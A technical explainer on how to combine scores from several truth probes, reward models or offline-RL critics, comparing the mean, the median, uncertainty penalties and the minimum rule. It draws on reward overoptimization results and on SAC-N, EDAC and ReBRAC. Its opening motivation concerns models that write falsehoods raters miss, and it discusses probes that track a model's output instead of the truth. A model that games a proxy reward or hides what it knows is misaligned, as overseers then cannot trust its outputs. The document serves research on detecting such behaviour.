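# Taking the most cautious of several truth probes: what pessimistic reward-model and value ensembles suggest

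## Reward models, value estimates, truth probes and ways to combine them

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text) and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers build them because a model's written answers can be false even when its activations contain the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*: a model trained to imitate human text can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to write falsehoods that raters miss.

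A developer who trains truth probes usually ends up with more than one, because different layers, training sets and fitting methods yield different probes. Several of them may pass every available check yet disagree on a new statement. A cautious way to settle on one score is the minimum rule, which reports the lowest score that any of the probes gives. Hardly anyone has tested this rule on truth probes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines probes by weighted sums of their scores instead. Much more evidence comes from work on reward models, which score a language model's responses, and on value functions in offline reinforcement learning, which use a fixed dataset to estimate the long-run payoff of actions. In both fields, people also have several learned scores for the same thing and have to settle on one.

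### Reward models and overoptimization

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers usually start from a language model, add an output that produces one number, and fit it to pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_2$ is

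$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit. This is harmless for a single reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that a median or minimum across several models is meaningless if each has its own zero point. They added a term to the training objective that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

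There are two common ways to optimize a language model's output against a reward model. In best-of-n sampling the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward; the model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning the developer adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward responses become more probable. Either way the outputs move away from what the starting model would have produced, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

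$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the optimized one. (A model in this role is a "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that chooses what to do.) The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_0$ would seldom write. For best-of-n the usual formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point.

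The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimization exposes the difference. To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model play the human. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against a proxy and looked up the gold score of the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

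$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants for each method. Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ how fast it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than the starting model. The formula was more than a fit after the fact: Gao and his co-authors chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

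Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores. In these runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though this may depend on the training settings. The gold model is itself learned, so neither this experiment nor any ensemble study built on its design can detect the gold model's errors about human preferences. Gao and colleagues also caution that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

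Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise at larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Setting $K$ well below $\log M$ leaves improvement unused, while going well above it risks overoptimization. Because $\log M$ grows so slowly, more data increases the attainable gain only a little, which is one reason to try combining several reward models.

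### Value estimates and the offline problem

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. The Q-function, or critic, gives the expected total of future rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the recursion that the best possible Q-function satisfies:

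$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Q-learning computes this sum with the current network, then trains the network's estimate of the action's value to match it. Using the network's own estimates as part of its training targets is called bootstrapping.

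Errors can arise when the next state offers actions that the dataset does not contain. Suppose the best recorded action there is worth 50. An unrecorded action is truly worth 40, but the network has no data on it and estimates its value at 60. The maximum selects the 60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the preceding action then gets a target of 59.4 plus its immediate reward, when the correct target is 49.5 plus that reward. The error moves one step further back in the next round of training. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) states that the total error in one round is at most the new fitting error plus $\gamma$ times the largest expected error at the next state from the round before.

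An agent that can act in the world corrects an overestimate by trying the action, getting less reward than it predicted, and lowering the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this because it learns only from a fixed dataset. The policy also favours the actions with the highest estimates, so it drifts towards the errors. When Kumar and colleagues ran a standard actor-critic algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot, the actual returns were negative even though the value estimates were very large and positive. Adding data did not close the gap. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same problem, that the agent can't collect new state-action pairs to correct its estimates.

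A truth probe resembles a reward model more than a critic in that its score for one statement is not used as a training target for its score on another, so an error in one score does not spread to others. Part of the argument for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning concerns errors that do spread, and that part has no obvious counterpart in ordinary probing.

### Truth probes, with and without labels

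Most truth probes are linear. If $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer after the model has read a statement, the probe computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b),$$

where the vector $\theta$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ an offset. A supervised probe learns $\theta$ from statements with known truth values. The common method is logistic regression, which picks the direction that best predicts the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also used a simpler one: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference between the two averages as $\theta$. They trained on plain sentences such as claims that a city lies in a certain country or that one number is larger than another. The difference-in-means probes classified about as well as the others, and intervening on the model along their directions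 had more effect on its output.

Contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It relies on a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation cannot both hold:

1. For each yes–no question, write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the activations for both, $h^+$ and $h^-$.
2. Subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each $h^+$ and the average of all "No" activations from each $h^-$. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text.
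3. Choose $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize, on average over the questions, the loss
$$\big[p(h^+) - (1 - p(h^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(h^+),\, p(h^-)\}^2.$$
4. Score a new question with the average of $p(h^+)$ and $1 - p(h^-)$.

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would give "Yes" a final score of 0.85.

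Over ten datasets the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained on labels. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model changed little, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing a perfectly consistent probe's scores leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored the probe by whichever of the two readings did better. The loss also does not single out truth, since other features can take opposite values on the two halves of a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that once the method has removed the "Yes"/"No" difference, the next most prominent feature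 may not be knowledge.

### Why several candidates survive

Labels can rule out some probes but still leave more than one that fits. For example, true sentences about cities pair a city with a country whose name is closely associated with it, and false ones don't, so a probe for close association fits the data as well as a probe for truth. Marks and Tegmark use this example to explain why adding the same sentences with the word "not" should help. Among the negated sentences, the false ones contain the closely associated names, so a probe for association no longer fits both sets. A probe for some other property could still fit if that property matches truth on both.

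Later work shows that a probe can pass its tests and then fail badly on a different kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.) A developer who had only the simple statements could not have told which probes would fail on the negations.

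Something similar happens with comparisons of numbers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's published results with those of classifiers given only the wording. On most of the truth datasets, wording alone does little better than chance, which suggests the probes detect more than wording. But when trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, the published probes scored 7 percent on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model.

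The labels used to train a truth probe may stand for either the correct answer or the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the output are meant to coincide, so a probe fitted there may track either one. Only Bob's prompts can separate the two, and on those, probes from middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while probes from later layers sometimes tracked the output. Mallen and colleagues also tried random directions, using labels only to decide which end meant "true", and found that reasonably accurate ones were common. Good accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the one direction that matters.

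A model may have no single truth direction. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes work in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed across dissimilar ones, and the researchers concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness. It is also easy to produce many candidate probes from a single model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) fits a probe to every attention head, one of the many parallel units within each layer, and ranks the heads by accuracy.

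### Rules for combining the scores

Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the scores that $k$ candidate probes give to one statement. The rules that researchers have tried on reward models carry over directly:

$$\text{mean: } \bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \qquad\quad \text{median: the middle score in order of size}$$

$$\text{minimum: } \min_i p_i \qquad\quad \text{uncertainty penalty: } \bar p - \lambda v \ \text{ or } \ \bar p - \lambda\sqrt{v}, \quad v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

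Here $v$ is the variance of the scores, its square root is the standard deviation, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement is penalized. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, penalized the variance; they call training on the minimum "worst-case optimization". Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation. Both penalties assume that disagreement marks the inputs about which the ensemble has learned little. This is plausible for critics, because training pulls them all towards the same values on actions in the dataset and lets them differ elsewhere.

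Suppose three probes score a statement 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. The mean is 0.65. The deviations from the mean are 0.25, 0.20 and −0.45, and their squares average 0.102, so the standard deviation is 0.32. The last column of the table shows the results if the third probe scores the statement 0.80 instead.

| Rule | 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
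| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the choice of rule decides whether the first statement passes as true, and the three scores alone don't show which verdict is right. The statement may be false, with two probes picking up close association and only the third tracking truth. In that case the minimum is right and the median is badly wrong. But the statement may instead be a true negation, and the third probe may come from a layer where negation reverses the score. The minimum then uses the score from the one faulty probe and wrongly rejects the statement.

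The variance penalty is mild here because probe scores lie between 0 and 1. Their variance cannot exceed 0.25, so a weight of one half never subtracts more than 0.125. Rewards have no such bounds, so a weight tuned on reward models is little help in choosing one for probes.

The minimum and the penalty are closer relatives than they look. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, treat the estimates of $N$ critics as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected minimum is then approximately

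$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right) s,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. The multiplier is about 0.9 for three critics, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for five hundred. So the minimum does have a caution setting after all, namely the size of the ensemble, and every additional member can only lower the score or leave it alone. The formula leans on independence, which candidate probes on the same model may well lack.

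Results on reward models and value estimates support three views about which number to report. The first is to take the minimum, because, as Coste and colleagues argue for reward models, one member that does not overestimate is enough to keep the score from being too high. The second is to average the scores, or to subtract a penalty and tune its weight, because under the minimum one faulty member can give a good answer a low score. The third is that no rule corrects errors that all the members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging more reward models removes their independent mistakes but converges on whatever bias they have in common. Taking the minimum does not remove a shared error either. If three probes give a falsehood 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the reported score is still 0.80.

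## The case for the minimum from offline reinforcement learning

### The lower of two critics

Researchers first took the minimum of two critics in online reinforcement learning, where the agent can keep acting in its environment. Value estimates tend to be too high even there. A policy picks actions with high estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be high when its error is positive. So a critic whose errors average zero over all actions still overestimates the actions the policy chooses. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured this on two simulated walking tasks. They averaged a standard algorithm's value estimates over 10,000 states, compared them with the returns its policy earned, and found a clear overestimate.

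An older remedy, double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses each to evaluate the actions that the other prefers. This would remove the bias if their errors were independent. But both critics learn from the same stored experience, and each supplies the other's training targets, so in some states the second critic's value is even higher than the first's. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore train both critics towards the lower of the two values:

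$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\}.$$

Clipped double Q-learning uses the minimum of two value estimates in its targets. This can make estimates too low, but underestimates spread less than overestimates. The policy favors actions with inflated values, and those values then enter the targets for earlier states. It avoids actions whose values are too low, so those errors mostly don't spread. This asymmetry matters less for a truth probe used to check given statements, because scoring a true statement too low produces a wrong verdict.

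Removing the minimum from TD3, the full algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on a four-legged robot, from 4,565 to 2,579 on a two-legged walker and from 3,305 to 1,837 on a one-legged hopper. On a fourth robot, removing it made little difference (9,533 with the minimum, 9,793 without). Plain double Q-learning did worse than the minimum on all four. Fujimoto and colleagues also remarked in passing that the expected minimum of several estimates falls as their variance rises, so taking the minimum favours states with reliable estimates. The offline work builds on that remark.

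### From two critics to several hundred

Earlier offline methods had used the lower of two critics alongside other safeguards. An and colleagues wanted to know what the minimum does by itself. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), which already uses clipped double Q-learning and gives the policy a small bonus for staying random, and raised the number of critics from 2 to $N$. One training step of the result, SAC-N, runs as follows:

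1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
2. Let the current policy propose an action $a'$ in $s'$. Score it with slowly updated copies of all $N$ critics and keep the lowest score.
3. Compute one target, $r + \gamma\big(\min_j Q_j(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a'\mid s')\big)$, where the last term is the bonus for randomness.
4. Move every critic's estimate for $(s,a)$ towards that target.
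5. Adjust the policy so that the lowest of the $N$ values for its own actions goes up, again with the bonus.

Taking the minimum keeps inflated values out of the training targets in step 2, and in step 5 it stops the policy from favoring an action that gets a high value from only some of the critics. Truth probes don't train on each other's scores, so only the second effect could have a counterpart for them.

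The main test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its Gym tasks cover three simulated robots (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d) with six datasets each, recorded by policies ranging from random to expert. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert trained online. The last column of the table gives the result on a much smaller dataset of people demonstrating how to turn a pen with a robotic hand.

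| Method | Use of critics | Average of 18 Gym tasks | hopper-medium | pen-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none; copies the recorded actions | 49.9 | 54.1 | 25.8 |
| SAC | minimum of 2 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| REM | randomly weighted averages | 6.2 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| CQL | lowers the values of unrecorded actions | 73.7 | 61.9 | 35.2 |
| SAC-N | minimum of 10 to 500 | 84.5 | 100.3 | 9.5 |
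| EDAC | minimum of 10 to 50, with diverse gradients | 85.2 | 101.6 | 52.1 |

SAC is SAC-N with two critics, so the rise from 16.2 to 84.5 comes from adding critics and nothing else. The REM row suggests that a large ensemble is not enough without the minimum. An and colleagues tried up to 1,000 critics for REM, which averages them, and it still scored below plain copying. (This comparison is a little unfair to REM, which other researchers designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions.)

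CQL, or conservative Q-learning, was the best earlier method. It lowers the values of actions outside the data even when there is no reason to doubt them. SAC-N penalizes an unfamiliar action only if the critics disagree about it, and its policies chose from a wider range of actions than CQL's. Combining the two kinds of caution did not help, as CQL's score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with 2 critics to 43.7 with 100.

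The number of critics needed varied widely. An and colleagues used 10 for halfcheetah, 20 for most walker2d datasets and 200 or 500 for hopper. On datasets that recorded an agent's entire training, five or fewer were enough to do well. They tuned $N$ by running the trained policies in the simulator. A developer of truth probes has no such simulator for statements whose truth is in doubt, and would have to choose the ensemble size some other way.

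### Why the minimum acts as a penalty

For two critics the link is exact. The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them:

$$\min\{Q_1, Q_2\} = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}.$$

The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so the lower score always equals their mean minus one standard deviation, whatever distribution the scores come from.

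For $N$ critics, suppose again that the estimates are independent normal draws with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Write each as $Q_j = m + sZ_j$, where $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable. Since $s$ is positive, the lowest $Q_j$ belongs to the lowest $Z_j$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big] = m + s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Z_j\big] = m - c(N)\,s.$$

The multiplier $c(N)$, which An and colleagues approximate with the formula given earlier, depends only on the size of the ensemble. It is about 0.6 for 2 critics and grows very slowly, from 1.6 for 10 critics to 3.0 for 500.

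This helps only if $s$ is larger for actions whose value estimates are less reliable. Step 4 of the algorithm makes it larger there because it brings the critics into agreement only on recorded actions. On other actions, each critic extrapolates from its own random starting weights. An and colleagues checked this with ten critics on the halfcheetah-medium dataset. Throughout training, the gap between the mean and the minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions drawn from the policy that had recorded the data. This difference grew as they added critics.

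Take the earlier example of a recorded action worth 50 and an unrecorded one that is truly worth 40 but has an estimate of 60. Suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 on the recorded action and 8 on the other. The expected minimum is then:

| Critics | Recorded action | Unrecorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

The policy still prefers the worse action with two or five critics, but switches to the better one with ten. This need for more critics is probably the main reason SAC fails on these datasets even though it already uses a minimum.

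For truth probes, the labelled statements correspond to the recorded actions. Candidate probes agree on them, since otherwise some would have failed the checks. Their disagreement elsewhere can't come from random starting weights, because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and refitting it from another random start gives the same probe.

### EDAC and the directions in which nobody disagrees

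SAC-N had two weaknesses. It needed several hundred critics on hopper, which took a lot of computation, and it did poorly on pen-human, where it scored 9.5 with 100 critics while behaviour cloning scored 25.8 by copying the demonstrations. The pen-human dataset has only 5,000 transitions, from 25 demonstrations, while most of the Gym datasets have a million. An and colleagues suggest that its small size partly explains the low score.

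When they looked into the hopper results, they found that SAC-N did badly when the critics' gradients were closely aligned. The gradient $g_j = \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ gives the direction in which a small change to the action raises critic $j$'s value fastest. Suppose that all the critics agree on a recorded action $a$, and consider a nearby action $a + kw$, a small distance $k$ away in the direction $w$. To a first approximation,

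$$Q_j(s, a+kw) \approx Q(s,a) + k\, w\cdot g_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{Var}_j\big[Q_j(s,a+kw)\big] \approx k^2\, w^{\top} \mathrm{Var}(g)\, w.$$

Disagreement about the new action therefore depends on how much the gradients differ along $w$. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Scale every gradient to length 1. The variances of the gradients in all directions then add up to $1 - \|\bar g\|^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient.
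2. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the average gradient is almost as long as each single one, and the total is at most $\varepsilon(N-1)/N$.
3. An action with $d$ dimensions divides this total among $d$ perpendicular directions, so at least one of them gets no more than $\varepsilon(N-1)/(Nd)$.

The critics' values hardly differ along that direction, so their minimum is barely lower than their mean. The policy can therefore move away from the data in that direction with almost no penalty. For a three-dimensional action and gradients with similarities of at least 0.9, the standard deviation along the weakest direction is at most about $0.18k$, compared with $0.58k$ if the gradients pointed evenly in all directions. Adding critics can partly compensate by raising $c(N)$, but only at the slow rate given above.

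EDAC, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic, attacks the alignment directly. It adds to the critics' training loss the term

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

again with gradients of length 1, so that training pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions. Ideally it would maximize the variance along the weakest direction, but that is expensive to compute. The term raises the total variance instead, and when the total is as large as possible the gradients can spread evenly and leave no weak direction.

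On hopper-medium, an agent with 50 critics scored 7.3 without the diversity term and 101.6 with it at $\eta = 1$. SAC-N needed 500 critics to reach a similar score, 100.3. On pen-human, EDAC scored 52.1 with 20 critics. But too much diversity lowers the score. On data from a random hopper policy, it fell from 25.3 to 6.7 when $\eta$ went from 0 to 1, and on another hopper dataset it fell from 101.0 to 20.6 when $\eta$ went from 1 to 5.

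An and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding critics for giving different values. On the walker2d-expert dataset, its raw return was at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. In the strongest version, the standard deviation of the critics' values was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, so taking the minimum penalized recorded actions almost as much as random ones. EDAC's figures were 1.2 and 10.5. For an ensemble to be useful for pessimism, its members need to agree on familiar inputs as well as differ on unfamiliar ones.

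The gradient argument applies almost unchanged to linear probes. Before it is squashed to a number between 0 and 1, a probe's score is $\theta\cdot h + b$, and its gradient is $\theta$ everywhere, so the approximation above becomes exact. But EDAC spreads 10 to 50 gradients over an action with a few dimensions, or 24 for the robotic hand, whereas a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions and a developer may have only a handful of probes. As long as none of the probe directions is a linear combination of the others, all the scores rise together along some direction in activation space, and diversifying so few probes cannot prevent this. Whether real statements ever move activations in that direction is an empirical question.

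### What the theory guarantees

The experiments have some theoretical backing. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the losses of an offline policy to three sources. The first is that the data may not cover what the best policy would do, which no algorithm can repair. The second is imperfect optimization. The third, called spurious correlation, arises because the same dataset determines both the errors in the estimates and the choice of policy, so the policy tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

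In their example, a learner makes a single decision. One action has a true average reward of 1 and appears in the data 10,000 times. Another 100 actions have a true average of 0 and appear once each, and rewards have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 single observations will typically be about 2.5, so a learner that picks the highest observed average chooses a worthless action. Subtracting a penalty of $3/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of observations, lowers the well-tested action to 0.97 and the highest of the others to about −0.5, so the learner chooses correctly.

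The general result requires a penalty $\Gamma$ that is at least as large as the estimation error for all actions at once, with high probability. For a single decision the proof takes one line. Let $\mu$ be the true value, $\hat\mu$ the estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action with the highest $\hat\mu - \Gamma$. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

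The outer inequalities hold because $\Gamma$ covers the error, and the middle one because $\hat a$ has the highest penalized estimate. The loss is at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$, so the bound depends on how well the data cover the best action, however many bad actions are poorly covered. For sequential decisions, Jin and colleagues prove the same bound with the penalties summed along the path the best policy would take. In problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they give a formula for a valid penalty and show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

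The single-decision version of the case for pessimism doesn't involve bootstrapping. It involves only noisy scores and someone who picks the highest, so it could apply to truth probes. It also depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook.

The guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the estimation error. In the linear setting, Jin and colleagues derive such a penalty from how often the data contain similar cases, but there is no such proof for the spread of a neural ensemble. The guarantee extends to the minimum of several scores only if, on practically every input that might be chosen, at least one member scores no higher than the true value. A shared error that makes every member score too high violates this condition.

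The penalty should also be no larger than necessary, because the bound grows with it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls a penalty based on the largest possible variation in returns overly pessimistic compared with one based on the variation in the data.

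### Large ensembles against a few well-tuned critics

Later work has made large ensembles look less necessary. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, timed the main algorithms on identical hardware. SAC-N took less than two hours to reach its published score on a typical dataset but up to nine on the slowest, and EDAC took about as long because it needed more training steps. They then raised the batch size from 256 transitions to 10,000, and the learning rate to match, without otherwise changing the algorithm. This version needed at most 50 critics, whereas SAC-N had needed up to 500. It averaged 93.4 over nine Gym tasks, level with EDAC and slightly above SAC-N's 92.6.

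Their explanation is that disagreement takes time to develop. During training, the critics' disagreement on recorded actions levels off while their disagreement on random actions keeps growing, and large batches speed this up. With ten times as many training steps, small batches reached a similar ratio between the two, so some of SAC-N's extra critics were making up for training that had stopped too early.

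ReBRAC, introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), takes a different approach and uses only two critics. It builds on TD3 and penalizes the policy for straying from the recorded actions. It applies a similar penalty in the critics' targets, with a separate weight. ReBRAC averaged 81.2 on the same 18 Gym tasks, a few points below SAC-N and EDAC. On pen-human it scored 103.5, about twice EDAC's result and eleven times SAC-N's. The two sets of experiments used different tuning procedures and numbers of runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap on pen-human is too wide for those differences in method to explain. Staying close to the data seems to provide most of the benefit of using several hundred critics, and to work better when data are scarce.

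Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, compared ten algorithms, including SAC-N and EDAC, on nine datasets and gave each the same budget for tuning in the simulator. No algorithm did well on every dataset. For at least some budgets, ReBRAC performed best on five datasets and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, on four. Jackson and colleagues consider these two the clearest baselines for future work. They nonetheless describe taking the minimum as the most common way to combine critics when training a policy.

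*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), the newest version of ReBRAC, uses four critics and puts their mean, rather than their minimum, into the training targets. It keeps the minimum for improving the policy and for choosing actions at test time, when it draws 32 candidate actions, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest minimum. The method averaged 74.8 on ten groups of tasks from OGBench, a harder benchmark, where the next-best method averaged 52.3.

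Replacing the mean in the targets with the minimum, and changing nothing else, cut the average on six development tasks from 63.7 to 4.2. Minimum targets don't always do this much harm, since the search over settings also found competitive runs that used them when other settings differed. Using two critics instead of four lowered performance by only 4.7 percent. Tarasov and Katzschmann ruled out larger ensembles in advance to save computation, so their results don't show whether more critics would have helped. They also didn't try a mean at the selection step on those tasks, so they didn't measure how much the minimum contributes there. Still, the strongest current method is encouraging for the minimum rule on probes, because it drops the minimum from bootstrapping, which probes don't do, and keeps it for selection, which they might face.

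Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise other objections to SAC-N. Besides objecting to the computation that large ensembles require, they argue that the spread among critics often reflects randomness in the environment as well as a lack of data, although only a lack of data calls for caution. They also show that SAC-N's minimum ignores how the values of different actions are related. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 0 and another values them at 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 according to both critics, but SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, gets 0 and 0, and values the policy at 0. Chenreddy and Delage propose taking the worst case over sets of action values that are plausible together.

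The same thing can happen with truth probes. If one probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1, and a second probe gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.1 for both. Each probe is consistent by itself, but the minimum scores imply that the statement and its negation are both probably false.

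## The case for the minimum from reward models

### When the lowest score cannot be too high

Reward models don't bootstrap, so for them, as for truth probes, the case for the minimum rests on selection alone. Let $R^*(y)$ be the true quality of a response $y$ and $R_1,\dots,R_k$ the scores from the ensemble. Suppose that for every response a developer might pick, at least one member does not overestimate it, so that $R_i(y) \le R^*(y)$ for some $i$. That member may differ from one response to the next. The minimum $m(y) = \min_i R_i(y)$ then never exceeds the true quality, and for the response $\hat y$ with the highest minimum,

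$$R^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; m(\hat y) \;=\; \max_y m(y).$$

If responses are ranked by their minimum score, the chosen response is at least as good as that score, provided at least one reward model doesn't overrate it. For example, suppose three reward models give scores of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.6 to a response truly worth 2, and 5, 4 and −0.5 to a response truly worth 0. Ranking by the mean selects the second response, by 2.8 to 1.8, but ranking by the minimum selects the first, by 1.6 to −0.5, even though two of the three models badly overrate the second.

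If we add a member that gives every response the lowest possible score, the condition holds whatever the other members do, because that member never overestimates anything. But every response now has the same minimum, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees only that the chosen response is no worse than the worst possible one.

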